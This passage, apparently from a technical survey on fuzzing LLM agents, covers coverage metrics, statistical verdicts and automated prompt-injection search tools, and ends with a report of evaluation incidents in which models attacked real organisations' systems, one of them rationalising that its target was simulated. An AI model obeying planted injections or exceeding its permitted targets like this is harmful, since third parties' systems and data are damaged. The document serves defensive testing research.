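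The comparison favours ASA-Fuzz because it searches for new boards and the score is the number of new boards. Its operators also encode how the pieces move, so the result doesn't isolate the benefit of counting states. Another fuzzer in the study, SGFuzz, tracks program state but has no chess rules built in, and its median test made only two effective moves. The program also contains a planted bug that only a series of legal moves can trigger. The evaluation doesn't report that ASA-Fuzz triggered it, so the large number of boards is not evidence that the method finds more failures.

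### Applying state coverage to the log folder

For an LLM agent, the corresponding state is the environment *E*ₙ at the end of the run. Each of the six logs is either present or gone, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible outcomes. Run 1 leaves the three recent logs and run 2 leaves the three old ones, so their outcomes differ even though their tool sequences match. Run 4 reads every file first but ends with the same folder as run 1, so those two runs have the same outcome. The order of deletions no longer matters either.

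Counting final states can overstate coverage here, unlike in the chess program, because the fuzzer itself changes the environment. If it renames a log before the run, the final state is new even if the agent does nothing. The signature should therefore record what changed between *E₀* and *E*ₙ.

Larger folders need a coarser measure. With 60 logs there are about 10¹⁸ possible outcomes, and almost every mistake would count as new. The tester could instead record two facts: whether any log past the limit remains, and whether the agent deleted any log within the limit. The five runs then fall into four groups:

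| | No recent log deleted | Recent log deleted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No old log remains | Runs 1 and 4 | Run 5 |
| An old log remains | Run 3 | Run 2 |

Coverage is already 100%, although the tester hasn't tried a locked file, two conflicting limits or a note about an audit. Both outcomes in the right-hand column are failures, so a safe agent would never score more than 50%. As with FLARE's misbehaviours, a low score can mean that the tests were weak or that the agent behaved well.

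Some differences in an agent's behaviour don't show in the folder. An agent that deletes nothing and falsely reports success ends in the same state as run 3, where the agent asked a sensible question. An agent that emails the logs to a stranger before cleaning up ends in the same state as run 1. Yin and colleagues call this problem *state aliasing*. They designed a step in which a model adds detail to the definition of a state when the search stalls, but didn't test it in the case study.

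### Paths from hostile content to harm

A tester looking for indirect prompt injections can choose a narrower set of behaviours, those that connect hostile text to a harmful action. He, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *ASPIRE*, a preprint, organise the search around these connections. Their tool first reads the descriptions of the agent's tools and builds a graph of possible paths:

injection environment → reading tool → what the agent sees → planning → action tool → changed state

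An *injection environment* is a place that can hold hostile text, such as an inbox or a calendar. As tests run, ASPIRE records the evidence for each link and marks it as untested, supported, blocked, dependent on conditions, or tested enough. In the preprint's example, the agent read a hostile calendar entry in all four tests and sent the attacker's email in two. A confirmation step blocked another route, and the route into the agent's memory was still untested.

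Two components driven by language models use the graph to choose tests. The Explore expert looks for harms that no test has yet produced. The Exploit expert repeats successful attacks, repairs attacks that nearly worked and tries them elsewhere. Each proposes a triple (*C*, *M*, *E*) of a consequence, a method of manipulation and an injection environment. ASPIRE then writes the hostile content to place in that environment and an ordinary user request that should lead the agent to read it. A campaign has eight rounds of up to 16 tests each.

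Rule-based checks have to confirm that the harm occurred, and the trajectory has to link it to the hostile text. If an attack fails, a model identifies where it stopped. For example, the agent may never have read the text, or may have read it and ignored it. The next round can then change the part that failed.

He and colleagues count each triple with at least one successful test as a *unique vulnerability*, and ASPIRE found up to 96. The Explore expert alone found 81, and 40.0% of its tests succeeded. The Exploit expert alone found only 24, although 45.5% of its tests succeeded, so success rate is a poor measure of a search's breadth.

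The count of 96 would be higher if ASPIRE divided the categories more finely. Two disguises for the same unauthorised payment, planted in the same inbox, count as two vulnerabilities if they use different methods. The Explore expert can also add new consequences during a campaign. Nobody knows how many triples would work, so there is no total to compare with the 96.

Tools and environments do have a known total. ASPIRE ran on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a set of test environments for daily life, GitHub and shopping, where tasks often need more steps. The table shows how many of each took part in a successful attack:

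| | AgentDojo | AgentDyn | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Injection environments | 13 of 13 | 14 of 14 | 27 of 27 |
| Tools that read content | 37 of 37 | 23 of 24 | 60 of 61 |
| Tools that change state | 25 of 27 | 27 of 63 | 52 of 90 |

An inbox counts as covered after one successful attack, no matter how many others could start there, so 27 of 27 is a weaker result than it looks. The search fell short more clearly on tools that change state, where ASPIRE exploited only 7 of 23 in AgentDyn's shopping tasks. He et al. attribute this to tools that work only after several earlier steps have succeeded. They also warn that a failed attack doesn't prove security, so the 36 AgentDyn tools that ASPIRE didn't exploit may be safe or just hard to reach.

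Coverage also hides how evenly the findings are spread. He and colleagues measure this with normalised entropy:

*H* = −Σ *pₖ* ln *pₖ* / ln *K*

Here *pₖ* is the share of vulnerabilities in category *k*, and *K* is the number of categories. The score is 1 if every category is equally common and 0 if all the findings fall into one. For consequences, the score was 0.90 with Gemini-3.7-Flash running the search and 0.59 with the smaller Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite. Both models reached most injection environments, but the smaller one kept finding the same few kinds of harm.

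### What the measures count and miss

Some of these measures are fractions and others are counts. How reliable a fraction is depends on its total, which may come from a model, the tester's own operators or the system under test.

| Measure | What is counted | Divided by | Who supplies the total | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FLARE, within agents | Behaviours that a model recognises in the logs | Listed tasks and misbehaviours | A model, from the code and instructions | Behaviours that aren't on the list |
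| FLARE, between agents | Orders in which agents took turns | Permitted orders | A model, from the code and the framework's rules | What each agent did in its turn |
| U-Fuzz, obligations | Planned changes that led to a valid test | Changes that apply to the current seeds | The fuzzer's operators and records | How the agent responded |
| U-Fuzz, memories | Memories retrieved at least once | All stored memories | The memory system | Whether the agent retrieves and uses them reliably |
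| Clusters of behaviour (Kang and colleagues) | Groups of similar crashes | Nothing | Nobody | Behaviour in runs that didn't crash |
| ASA-Fuzz, states | Distinct program states | Nothing | Nobody, though a model defines a state | Differences outside the chosen variables |
| ASPIRE, triples | Combinations with at least one successful attack | Nothing | Nobody, though models propose the categories | How many remain, and how often each one works |
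| ASPIRE, reach | Environments and tools involved in a successful attack | All those in the test environments | The test environments | Other attacks through the same tool |

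## Coverage when the same test gives different runs

Most coverage measures mark a signature, behaviour or state as covered after one run reaches it. With an agent, the same test can produce different trajectories, and one run shows only one of them. A fuzzer can therefore attribute a behaviour to a mutation when the unaltered seed sometimes produces it too, and it can miss a failure that occurs in only a small share of runs.

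### False novelty and missed failures

Suppose the log-cleaning agent lists the folder and deletes the three old files in 95% of runs of the original case. In the other 5%, it reads a file first. The fuzzer runs the original case once and sees the common path. It then makes 40 mutants and runs each once. The mutations don't affect the agent's behavior; for example, one changes a file in a folder the agent never opens. On average, two of the 40 runs take the rare path (40 × 0.05), and there is an 87% chance that at least one does (1 − 0.95⁴⁰).

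The first of these mutants joins the corpus because its behaviour is new, even though the mutation didn't cause that behaviour. VeriGrey would give this mutant the full three points of energy, and so make three more mutants from a seed no better than the original. An agent is also likely to have more than one rare path. If it had twenty, each taken in 1% of runs, a fifth of all ineffective mutants would take one of them.

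The second error follows from similar arithmetic. If a failure has probability *p* in each run, *n* independent runs all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which gave the 35% in the earlier example of ten runs. To have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once, the tester needs

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

which gives 29 runs for a 10% failure, 59 for a 5% failure and 299 for a 1% failure. Ten runs without a failure therefore prove little. Even if the agent failed 26% of the time, ten clean runs in a row would still happen once in twenty tries. Dai and colleagues ran each ABTest case only once per agent, so they would have missed most failures this rare.

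One bad run shows that an agent can fail, but not that the mutation caused the failure. A fuzzer should therefore save every failure, and use repeated runs to choose which mutants to mutate further.

### From "covered" to a probability

Instead of marking a signature as covered, a tester can estimate how often a given test reaches it. If *k* of *n* runs produce the signature, the estimate is *p̂* = *k*/*n*. The Wilson interval, which *AgentAssay* also uses, shows how uncertain this is:

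[*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For a 95% interval, *z* is 1.96. Two runs out of ten give an interval from 6% to 51%, and six out of ten give 31% to 83%. The tester can then count the signature as covered only if the lower end of the interval is above, say, 20%, as it is for six runs out of ten but not for two.

The right threshold depends on the purpose. Seeing a behaviour once is enough to show that it is possible. A developer who wants a test to exercise the error-recovery code after every change needs the test to reach that code reliably. ChainFuzzer sets a reliability threshold by requiring a request to work five times in a row. This is fairly loose, since a request that works only 55% of the time has a 5% chance of passing.

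To find out whether a mutation caused a new signature, the tester has to compare the mutant's runs with repeated runs of the unaltered seed. In the log example, when a mutant produces a new signature, the fuzzer could rerun the mutant ten times and keep it only if the signature appears in at least three of those reruns. The run that first produced the signature doesn't count, because the fuzzer selected the mutant for that result.

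| Effect of the mutation | Rate of the new signature | Chance that the mutant passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5%, as in the seed | 1% |
| Makes a rare path common | 50% | 95% |
| Causes a rare path that the seed never takes | 10% | 7% |

Only mutants that look new need reruns, so the 40 ineffective mutants take about 60 runs in total, compared with 400 if the fuzzer ran each one ten times. But the last row shows that a rule that removes false novelty also discards most mutants that cause a rare behaviour.

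The rule also depends on knowing how often the seed itself takes the rare path. If the seed never takes it in 20 runs, the true rate could still be as high as 14%. At that rate, an ineffective mutant passes about 15% of the time instead of 1%.

### Estimating what remains unseen

After a few hundred runs, a tester may want to know how likely the next run is to show something new. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, borrows the answer from ecology, the source of AgentAssay's path estimate too. Each run corresponds to an animal in a sample and its signature to a species. The Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next run brings a new signature is

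*Û* = *f*₁/*n*

where *f*₁ is the number of signatures seen exactly once and *n* is the number of runs. To see why, take any run out of the sample and check whether its signature still appears among the others. It doesn't if the signature occurred only once, so *f*₁/*n* is the share of runs that would have looked new if they had come last.

Suppose 200 runs of the log cleaner, each with a mutant chosen at random, produce 14 signatures, six of which occur only once. The estimated chance that the next run produces a new signature is 6/200, or 3%, so the tester can expect one about every 33 runs.

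Böhme demonstrates the estimate on a campaign in which AFL tested libjpeg-turbo, a library for reading images. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had occurred exactly once, so the chance of a new path was about seven in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had occurred exactly once, and the chance fell to about eight in ten million. AFL also displays the time since the last discovery, which fell from 18 minutes to 31 seconds between the two checks and would have suggested that new paths were becoming more likely.

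If no run has failed, *Û* also estimates an upper limit on the chance that the next run will fail. Böhme derives this by treating the signature and the verdict together as the species. Any failing run would then belong to an unseen species, so the chance of failure is included in the total probability of unseen species. The limit covers only failures the oracle can detect. For the log cleaner it would be 3%, which is high for an agent that deletes files.

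The estimate is also rough with so few runs. Böhme cites a proof that its mean squared error is below 1/*n*. That makes the error tiny for AFL's millions of inputs, but with 200 runs it guarantees only that the typical error is below about seven percentage points, which is more than twice the estimate.

The result also depends on what the signature includes. If it includes full arguments, nearly every run is unique and *Û* stays close to 100%, however thorough the testing. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), a preprint that applies Good-Turing estimates to machine-learning systems, likewise treats the definition of a state as a key step. It also counts states observed fewer times than a threshold as a risk, along with states that never appeared.

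### Why a guided search breaks the estimate

*STADS* requires the same input to produce the same species every time, and an agent doesn't meet that requirement. Böhme handles randomness by treating any chance events as part of the input. Each draw then consists of the request, the environment and the chance events, written (*q*, *E₀*, *ω*) in the earlier notation.

Repeated runs of one unaltered seed fit this model well, because only *ω* changes. They also let the tester estimate false novelty directly. If 50 runs of the seed produce four signatures that each occur only once, about 8% of ineffective mutants will look new after those 50 runs.

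The model fits a whole campaign less well because it assumes that each signature keeps roughly the same probability throughout, while a coverage-guided fuzzer changes these probabilities on purpose. Suppose one mutant makes the listing tool return an error, and the agent enters its recovery code for the first time. The fuzzer adds the mutant to the corpus and starts altering it. These new variants are much more likely to reach other recovery paths, so the chance of a new signature rises just after it was estimated to be low.

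This happened in Böhme's campaign, where AFL had covered 70.5% of the library's statements after ten minutes and was forecast to reach 71.7% five minutes later. It reached 83.3%, a jump that Böhme attributes to AFL's adaptive sampling. He argues that the bias shrinks as discoveries slow down, and most of his later forecasts were within a percentage point of the actual coverage. At AFL's average speed, however, the jump came after roughly a million inputs, so an agent campaign of a few thousand runs may end before the bias shrinks.

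In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) analyse this adaptive bias and propose two classes of estimators to deal with it. The problem isn't fully solved for ordinary fuzzers. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues still describe it as an obstacle to estimating how much coverage a fuzzer can reach.

A tester can avoid the bias by pausing the search, freezing the corpus and the mutation rules, and drawing a fresh batch of tests at random. The estimate from that batch is sound, but it applies only to tests the frozen fuzzer would produce.

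Checking the estimate repeatedly and stopping when it looks low enough introduces another bias. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026), a preprint, develops an estimator that remains valid whenever the tester stops. It also points out that testing an AI system before release is usually meant to cover what users will do with it. A fuzzer's mutants are unusual by design, so a 3% chance of a new signature during fuzzing doesn't predict the chance in ordinary use.

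### Statistical verdicts in AgentAssay

*AgentAssay* applies the same reasoning to passes and failures. The developer sets a minimum pass rate, *θ*, and runs the test several times. The verdict is a pass if the whole Wilson interval is at or above *θ*, a failure if the whole interval is below it, and inconclusive otherwise. With *θ* at 85% and an agent that passes 90% of its runs, the results are:

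| Runs | Passed | Lower end of the interval | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 45 | 79% | Inconclusive |
| 100 | 90 | 83% | Inconclusive |
| 200 | 180 | 85.1% | Pass |

Even an agent that is comfortably above the limit may thus need 200 runs to prove it. To reduce the number, AgentAssay can use a sequential test, which checks the evidence after every run and stops once it is strong enough. Suppose the developer wants to distinguish a pass rate of 90% from one of 80%, with at most a 5% chance of failing a good agent and a 10% chance of passing a bad one. A score starts at zero and changes after each run:

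- a pass adds ln(0.8/0.9) = −0.12;
- a failure adds ln(0.2/0.1) = +0.69.

The agent passes when the score falls to −2.25 and fails when it rises to 2.89. Twenty passes in a row are enough for a pass and five failures in a row for a fail, and one failure cancels out about six passes. The test takes about 54 runs on average, whether the true rate is 90% or 80%, compared with about 100 for a test with a fixed number of runs. (*AgentAssay* gives 52 and 34, but the second figure doesn't follow from its formula.)

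A fuzzer could use the same method to check mutants. With the same error limits, it could distinguish the seed's 5% rate from a rate of 50% after two sightings in a row or four misses in a row. It would discard most ineffective mutants after four reruns instead of ten.

The reduction in test runs that *AgentAssay* reports needs more caution. In its comparison across four models and three kinds of task, the sequential test stopped after 22 runs, 78% fewer than the 100 used by the fixed test. But every run passed, so the sequential test always stopped at the same point, and the experiment didn't check whether it would detect an agent that had become worse.

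AgentAssay also condenses each trajectory into a *fingerprint* of 14 numbers, such as how often the agent used each tool, how long its output was and whether it recovered from errors. It then tests whether two sets of fingerprints differ. The preprint reports that this detected changes in behaviour 86% of the time, compared with 0% for tests based on pass rates. The pass-rate tests detected nothing because no pass rate had changed. The fingerprints may have picked up harmless differences, such as longer replies. Experiments with deliberately worsened agents are still in preparation.

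The 100% saving comes from analysing stored trajectories instead of running the agent. This is a good way to try out a new signature or oracle on old runs, and a violation found in a stored trajectory is a real one. But checking a new version of the agent requires new runs, as *AgentAssay* acknowledges.

All of these tests assume that the runs are independent and come from the same agent. That assumption fails if the provider reuses answers to identical requests or updates the model partway through. *AgentAssay* counters reused answers by varying the temperature between runs, but changing the temperature can also change the agent's failure rate. Alternating runs of the seed and the mutant is safer for a fuzzer, since an update would then affect both about equally.

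### The Go-Explore study

Chance also affects comparisons between search methods. Bhatt, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Large Empirical Case Study*, searched for prompt injections with Go-Explore, an algorithm first used to play difficult video games. Go-Explore keeps an archive of states, returns to one of them, tries altered actions from there, and archives any state that looks new. The agent's files contained hostile instructions from the start. They ran the search 28 times, for 20 seconds to three minutes each.

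Bhatt and colleagues compared two signatures. One contained only tool names. The other also included arguments, outputs and recent user messages, because an agent that refuses different harmful requests otherwise produces the same empty signature each time. They ran both for 90 seconds with five random seeds. (A random seed is the number that starts a program's random choices and is unrelated to the seeds in a corpus.)

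| Random seed | Findings, tool names only | Findings, detailed signature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 42 | 2 | 16 |
| 123 | 0 | 0 |
| 456 | 1 | 1 |
| 789 | 3 | 4 |
| 1337 | 3 | 2 |
| Average | 1.8 | 4.6 |

The study reports an eightfold spread between random seeds, but that number is the ratio of the 16 and the 2 in the first row, which are results for two signatures with the same random seed. Across random seeds, the detailed signature's findings ranged from 0 to 16. Without random seed 42, both signatures average exactly 1.75 findings, so their whole difference comes from that seed.

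Bhatt and colleagues suggest that the average settles after three or four random seeds, though they warn that they tried the seeds in only one order. If seed 42 had come last instead of first, the average for the detailed signature would have looked stable at 1.75 after four runs, then jumped to 4.6.

They also conclude that simple signatures beat complex ones, based on a single run that recorded only tool names. That run found all six of the *verified attacks* in the signature experiments, meaning cases where hostile text led directly to a dangerous action that succeeded. It lasted 150 seconds, used random seed 42 and had a prompt-injection filter switched on. A run with the detailed signature found none, but it lasted 90 seconds and had no filter, so the difference is not good evidence for either signature. In the five-seed comparison, the detailed signature produced more findings, but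 this is not good evidence either, because 70–90% of findings across the study were false alarms.

In another experiment, three one-minute runs with the same random seed produced 7, 0 and 0 findings. The results probably differed because the model still sampled its words at random. This suggests that the seed may not be the main source of the variation, and that some of what the study calls seed variance may be ordinary variation between runs.

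Twenty searches with different random seeds and no filter found 10 attacks of four types. A hundred searches found 54 attacks but no new types.

All of these results come from the July 2024 version of GPT-4o-mini, which refused most harmful requests. Bhatt and colleagues mention that the same approach found 132 to 144 attacks on gpt-oss-20b, which they left out of the study. With counts that high, chance would probably matter less, and the comparison between signatures could turn out differently.

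### Fixed seeds, replay and mock models

Testers can also remove some of the randomness instead of averaging over it.

| Method | What becomes repeatable | What it hides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fix the model's sampling seed | The model's random choices | Other paths that the same test could take |
| Replay recorded model replies | The input to the code around the model | How the model would react to a change |
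| Replay recorded tool results | What the agent reads | The results of calls that the recording doesn't contain |
| Use a mock model with scripted replies | A situation that the tester chooses | Whether the real model would ever get there |

A fixed sampling seed can help a developer reproduce one failure. It is less reliable with a model on a provider's servers, where small differences in rounding can still change a word. It also makes a failure that occurs in 10% of runs happen either every time or never. A fixed seed doesn't isolate the effect of a mutation either, because the same random numbers can select different words once the mutation changes the text the model reads.

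Replayed model replies can't show how an agent would react to a changed environment. Suppose a recording has the log cleaner correctly deleting three files, and the fuzzer then removes the retention setting. The replay deletes the same three files, although the real agent might have asked a question or deleted five. Replay can still test whether the surrounding code handles an error from the delete tool.

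In *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents*, Kohl, Kruse and colleagues (2026) describe how teams at BMW and Amazon Web Services use mock models. In one test of an assistant for drivers, a script supplies the greeting and the vehicle check. The real model takes over when the customer asks for winter tyres, and the test checks whether it books the right appointment. Kohl and colleagues warn that if a tester mocks every component, the test no longer shows how the components work together. They report that the method makes tests faster and easier to reproduce, but they haven't measured the benefit.

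Switching from a script to the real model partway through a run could let testers find rare failures with far fewer runs. Suppose the log cleaner runs into a tool error in 20% of runs and deletes a wrong file in half of those, for an overall failure rate of 10%. A tester needs 29 runs from the beginning for a 95% chance of seeing the failure, but only five if each one replays the run up to the error and then hands over to the real model. The overall failure rate is the 50% rate in those runs multiplied by the 20% chance of reaching the error, but that chance may be unknown if the tester invented the script.

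## Choosing the next test and running it safely

Even if a tester replays part of each run, an agent fuzzer completes far fewer tests than a conventional one. AFL averaged about 1,440 inputs a second in Böhme's libjpeg-turbo campaign. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a preprint on prompt injection, reports 305,400 agent runs in 23 hours on five graphics processors (GPUs), or about 3.7 a second. That is fast for an agent, and the target was a small open model, Qwen3.6-35B, with extended reasoning switched off.

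### What a run costs

The cost per run varies even more than the speed. The ABTest campaign on coding agents averaged about 65 cents per run. Damianakis and Psounis used 96 GPU-hours for 305,400 runs, which would cost about $190 at an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, or less than a tenth of a cent per run. Their runs were short AgentDojo tasks on their own machines, whereas coding agents work through long sessions on commercial models.

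At 65 cents a run, $1,000 buys about 1,540 runs, which AFL would get through in about a second. The number of mutants this covers depends on how often the tester repeats each one:

| Repeats | Runs per mutant | Mutants for $1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 1,540 |
| Ten reruns for each mutant that looks new (one in 20) | 1.5 | 1,030 |
| Ten runs for every mutant | 10 | 154 |
| Enough runs for a 95% chance of seeing a 5% failure | 59 | 26 |

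Writing a mutant can also take more computation than running it. PIMiner, a rival attack tool that Damianakis and Psounis tested on the same agent, generates about 11,500 tokens per attempt, mostly to compose the attack. Their own tool, AutoPI, generates about 500, including the agent's replies. In the same computing time, PIMiner could make 32 attempts per scenario and AutoPI 529. AutoPI got the agent to carry out the attacker's goal in 42.9% or 68.2% of scenarios, depending on its search strategy. PIMiner did so in 57.3% with far fewer attempts, so the number of attempts is a poor basis for comparing tools.

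Cost per finding is a poor way to compare methods, because it depends on how weak the target is and how finely the researchers divide their findings. ASPIRE costs at most $2 per unique vulnerability, according to He et al., while ABTest costs about $16 per critical anomaly, not including the cost of paying someone to review the evidence.

### Learning from success and failure alone

With so few runs, the fuzzer needs a good rule for choosing which seed to mutate next. VeriGrey and FLARE choose seeds by tool sequences and behaviours, but a tester outside the system may learn only whether an attack worked. The preprint *AGENTFUZZER* (Wang, Siu and colleagues, 2025) presents a fuzzer for this situation. The fuzzer, now better known as AgentVigil, searches for indirect prompt injections.

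This signal can't guide a search until an attack succeeds, so AgentVigil starts from templates that already work fairly often. Wang and colleagues collected them from earlier research, online sources and people's rules of thumb. Each template has blanks for details such as the user's task and the attacker's goal. A small model, GPT-4o-mini, mutates the templates with the same five operators that GPTFuzzer uses.

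Because of the blanks, AgentVigil can try one template on many tasks, which turns a yes-or-no signal into a graded one. Suppose a template succeeds on *k* of *n* pairs of a user task and an attacker's goal, and *m* of those pairs had resisted every earlier template. Its score is

*s* = *k*/*n* + *b* × *m*/*n*

where *b* sets the value of a new success. For example, let *b* be 1 and *n* be 20. Template A succeeds on 12 pairs, none of them new, and scores 0.60. Template B succeeds on only six, but two are new, so it scores 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40.

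The second term is a kind of coverage, but like GPTFuzzer's feedback it counts only successful attacks.

If AgentVigil always mutated the template with the highest score, it could spend the whole budget on variants of A. Instead, it chooses the template with the highest upper confidence bound:

UCB(*i*) = *sᵢ* + *c*√(ln(*V* + 1)/*vᵢ*)

Here *vᵢ* is the number of visits to template *i*, *V* is the total for all templates, and *c* controls how strongly the search favours rarely visited ones. (The published formula also contains a tiny constant, which hardly affects a template that has visits.) Each new mutant adds one visit to every template it descends from.

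Suppose A has 12 visits, B has three, and *c* is 0.5:

- A: 0.60 + 0.5 × √(ln 16/12) = 0.60 + 0.24 = 0.84
- B: 0.40 + 0.5 × √(ln 16/3) = 0.40 + 0.48 = 0.88

AgentVigil mutates B. This fourth visit lowers B's bound to 0.82, so A ranks ahead of B in the next round. If *c* were 0.2, AgentVigil would have chosen A in the first round too, by 0.70 to 0.59.

Wang and colleagues call this method Monte Carlo tree search, the name for a family of algorithms that game-playing programs use to explore moves. Those algorithms usually pass results back up the tree, so a move gets credit for the good positions it leads to. AgentVigil passes back only the visit counts, so a template that produces excellent mutants gets no credit for them and loses part of its bonus. AgentVigil also scores each new template on a random sample of tasks, so a template can keep a score that is too high if the sample happened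 to suit it.

### AgentVigil's results and their age

Wang and colleagues ran AgentVigil on AgentDojo for ten rounds of three mutants each, against an agent based on o3-mini. The benchmark's hand-written attacks succeeded on 38% of the task pairs. AgentVigil's starting templates succeeded on 63%, and the search raised this to 71%. So 25 of the 33 points gained came from better templates. The search contributed more on a set of web-browsing tasks, where 100 mutants raised the success rate against GPT-4o from 54% to 70%. That benchmark's own attacks had a success rate of 36%.

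When the researchers replaced the scoring and the tree search with random choice, progress on AgentDojo was much slower. They replaced both at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much the upper confidence bound contributed by itself.

They then tried the five best templates, without further fuzzing, on 173 new AgentDojo task pairs. A pair counts as a success if any of the five templates works.

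| Model and version | Hand-written attacks | AgentVigil's templates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o3-mini (December 2024), the fuzzing target | 34% | 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini (July 2024) | 28% | 43% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 25% | 19% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 8% | 4% |

The templates worked on new tasks, but on two of the three new models they did worse than the hand-written attacks. Results were also mixed on the web tasks, where templates developed against GPT-4o did better than the benchmark's attacks on GPT-4o-mini and an experimental Gemini 2.0 Flash but not on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A developer who tests an agent with templates evolved against another model may therefore underestimate its weaknesses.

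All the models in the table date from 2024. More recently, He and colleagues tested AgentXploit, a fuzzer by the same researchers that also chooses seeds by tree search, on agents based on Gemini-3.7-Flash. At most 0.3% of its tests succeeded, although it had worked well on older models such as Gemini-2.5-Flash.

### Exploiting a strong seed or spreading out

A search that rewards success tends to return to whatever worked first. Damianakis and Psounis measured the effect using a catalogue that sorts injections by how their text is built. It has six classes, divided into 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. AutoPI can search in two ways:

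- *Exploiting a seed.* AutoPI starts from the strong attack that comes with AgentDojo and keeps rewriting it.
- *Sweeping the catalogue.* AutoPI tries that attack once, writes one injection for each sub-technique, and then makes up to three new versions of each one that failed. This gives at most 1 + 132 × 4 = 529 attempts per scenario.

In both cases, a second model reads each failed run that AutoPI is about to build on and explains why the attack failed. AutoPI moves on to the next scenario after its first success. With up to 529 attempts per scenario against Qwen3.6-35B, the results were:

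| | Exploiting the seed | Sweeping the catalogue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scenarios broken | 67.0% | 42.9% |
| Techniques that worked at least once | 20 of 34 | 31 of 34 |
| Techniques that had worked after 100 attempts | 20 | 24 |

Exploiting the seed succeeded in far more scenarios but found no new technique after the first 100 attempts. Of its successes, 99% used one of the techniques in the original attack.

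The coverage comparison is biased towards the sweep, because AutoPI generates injections from the same catalogue that defines the score. The researchers therefore had another model label each successful injection from its text alone, and compared equal numbers of successes. The sweep's lead shrank to about 23 techniques against 15. The sweep also produced somewhat more varied text by a measure that doesn't use the catalogue.

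Damianakis and Psounis argue for spreading attempts across techniques because an attacker needs only one that works. A test that omits the technique to which the agent is most vulnerable overstates the agent's security, however many attempts it includes with the others. They cite Google DeepMind results in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but only 36% when the attacker had to use one particular technique. The general attacker evidently hadn't used that technique as effectively as it could have.

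Exploiting a seed makes sense only if the seed is good. AgentDojo's attack broke none of the 41 scenarios when reused on IPI Arena, a different benchmark. Rewriting the attack then broke 12, compared with 14 for the sweep.

Neither strategy worked well against Claude Haiku 5.5, a more resistant model. The original attack broke four of 97 scenarios on the first attempt. The sweep brought the total to six after 44,500 runs, or about 22,000 runs for each additional scenario.

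ASPIRE's Explore and Exploit experts had a higher success rate (52.4%) and found more vulnerabilities together than either did alone. When a single general-purpose model proposed the tests from the same graph, only 34.7% succeeded. ASPIRE also carries lessons from one campaign to the next, such as when to abandon a route that keeps failing. Without this memory, the success rate fell from 52.4% to 45.0%.

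These experiments all concern hostile text, so they don't show how to divide a budget among ordinary faults such as missing settings and locked files. But the same conflict arises with these faults. Suppose the log cleaner often deletes the wrong files when the retention setting is missing. A fuzzer that rewards failures could use the remaining 1,000 mutants on variations of that fault and never lock a file. It could instead try every operator a few times, then repeatedly pick the one with the highest upper confidence bound.

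### A fresh environment for every run

Suppose one mutant makes the log cleaner delete all six files, and the next run uses the same folder. The agent finds nothing to delete, and the fuzzer records a new signature that has nothing to do with the new mutation. To prevent this, each run needs its own copy of the environment. The program that provides it is the execution harness, which is separate from the agent's own harness. For each test it does the following:

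1. Restore a snapshot, which is a saved copy of the starting state *E₀*.
2. Apply the mutation and check that the mutant is valid.
3. Start the agent in a new session, with limits on time, tokens and tool calls.
4. Record the trajectory and every attempt to connect to something outside.
5. Compare the final state with the mutated starting state, save the difference and delete the copy.

A disk snapshot doesn't include everything that can change. A database may run on another server, and a provider may store the agent's memory. The clock also keeps moving. If the log files have fixed dates and the harness restores the snapshot two days later, the 29-day-old log will be 31 days old. It will then be past the 30-day limit, and an agent that correctly deletes it will fail the test. The harness therefore has to set the clock back or update the dates.

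Outside services need stand-ins, known as stubs. An email stub accepts a message and stores it for the oracle, but sends nothing. Its replies have to be realistic enough for the agent to continue. IPI Arena has a language model invent the tools' results, which avoids writing a stub for every tool but adds another source of randomness.

Failures in the test harness shouldn't affect which test the fuzzer runs next. If a lost connection or an unreadable reply spoils an attempt, AutoPI counts the attempt against its budget but leaves it out of the list of failed attacks that guides the next attempt.

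The isolated environment needs to block network access without relying on the agent's cooperation. If the agent's model runs on a provider's server, the harness can call it from outside that environment, so the tools inside need to reach only the stubs.

### When the isolation fails

In July 2026, Anthropic discovered that some of its test environments had never been isolated. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), its models broke into the real systems of three organisations during tests built with an outside company, Irregular. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, not fuzzing campaigns. The models had to break into a simulated machine and find a hidden piece of information. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

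In one exercise, the fictional target company had the same name as a real website's domain. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach the simulated company, attacked the real one instead, and obtained credentials and access to a database of production records. In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. In the last exercise, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

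The models responded differently to signs that the targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that they were real in all four runs and continued. Mythos 5 considered the possibility but persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. The research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. A tester therefore can't count on the agent to notice that the isolation has failed.

The incidents occurred in six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500. Someone reading 1,000 of those transcripts at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing one of the six. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by then hadn't noticed anything either. Anthropic writes that checking every route to the internet before the tests and monitoring the logs during them would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

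Before the campaign, the tester checks the isolation by trying to reach an outside server from every place where the agent's tools run, using each available route, including web requests, name lookups and package installers. If any attempt succeeds, the campaign doesn't start. The tester should repeat the check after any change to the set-up and keep a network traffic log outside the isolated environment, where the agent can't alter it.

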